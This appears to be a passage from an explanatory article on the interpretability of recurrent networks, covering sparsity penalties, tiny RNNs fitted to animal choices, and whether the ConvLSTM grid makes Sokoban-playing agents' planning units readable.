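For example, a network can produce the sequence −1, −1, 1 over and over with two units, A and B, that start at 1 and −1. At each step, it outputs B, then sets A to 1 if A and B were equal and to −1 if they weren't, and sets B to the opposite of the old A. A and B go from (1, −1) to (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and back. These rules are easy to check by hand, but a single tanh unit can't compute whether two inputs are equal, so the network needs a special activation function or more units.

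Sparsity should also make individual units more meaningful, because rotating a sparse weight matrix usually fills in the zeros. The penalty therefore gives the network preferred coordinates, which a plain linear network lacks. But training must balance the penalty against accuracy, so on a task that needs many connections, the network will end up either less accurate or still dense.

Another way to simplify a network is to use very few units. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks to the decisions of animals and humans. Networks with one to four units often outperformed classical cognitive models, which researchers design by hand.

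The behaviour of a very small network can be plotted in full. Suppose a one-unit network without a separate cell state uses an animal's previous choice between two levers, and whether it brought a reward, to predict the next choice. There are four possible inputs, so four curves, each showing the unit's next value as a function of its current one, describe everything the unit can do. However, one unit can hold only a simple summary of the past, which limits what the network can model. Small size also doesn't guarantee that a network can be understood, since ARC could not explain an *AlgZoo* network of 16 units.

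### Is the structure really responsible?

The switched network's structure clearly makes its units easier to interpret. The exact sum of contributions follows from the network's equations, so it would hold for any weights, including random ones. For the Sokoban agents, the claim that the grid makes units easier to interpret is empirical, and testing it requires a comparison with a network that has the same task, training and size but no grid.

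Guez and colleagues came closest to this. They replaced the ConvLSTM layers with ordinary LSTM layers and kept the agent's total number of weights similar (2.15 million instead of 2.04 million). After a billion steps of training, the agent with ordinary layers solved 74% of new levels, compared with 99% for the ConvLSTM agent. But they measured only performance and did not look for readable units in either agent.

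Even in this comparison, the layers differ in size as well as layout, because the ordinary layers had 200 units each instead of 3,200. The playable area has 64 squares, and a plan has to specify up to four directions for each, which makes up to 256 possible pushes. An ordinary layer has too few units to give each push its own, so it might use a distributed code simply for lack of units.

The agents also differ in skill, and an agent that solves fewer levels may have no good plan to find. Researchers could address this by comparing the fully trained ordinary agent with a ConvLSTM agent from early in training, using the same labelling and interventions on both. Guez and colleagues' ConvLSTM agent already solved 80% of levels after 20 million steps. In a separate training run, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the inhibition between directions had formed by 19 million steps, so an agent at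 this stage may already have readable channels. Testing a third agent, with a grid but separate weights for each square, would show whether the grid or the shared weights matter more.

The LSTM's memory may also have little to do with why the agent is easy to interpret. When Taufeeque and colleagues fixed the forget gates at their means at the start of every step, the agent solved only 2.7% fewer levels. It solved 21% fewer when they fixed the cell states in the same way, and none when they fixed the hidden state or any of the other gates. The plan therefore survives mainly because the hidden state feeds back into the network, rather than because the cells store it. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built from a ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory between steps.

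The grid probably helps because a Sokoban plan consists of moves on particular squares. It would be of little use to a language model that has to remember whether a subject is singular or plural. Lakretz and colleagues found interpretable units that track this in a plain LSTM, so built-in structure isn't always necessary.
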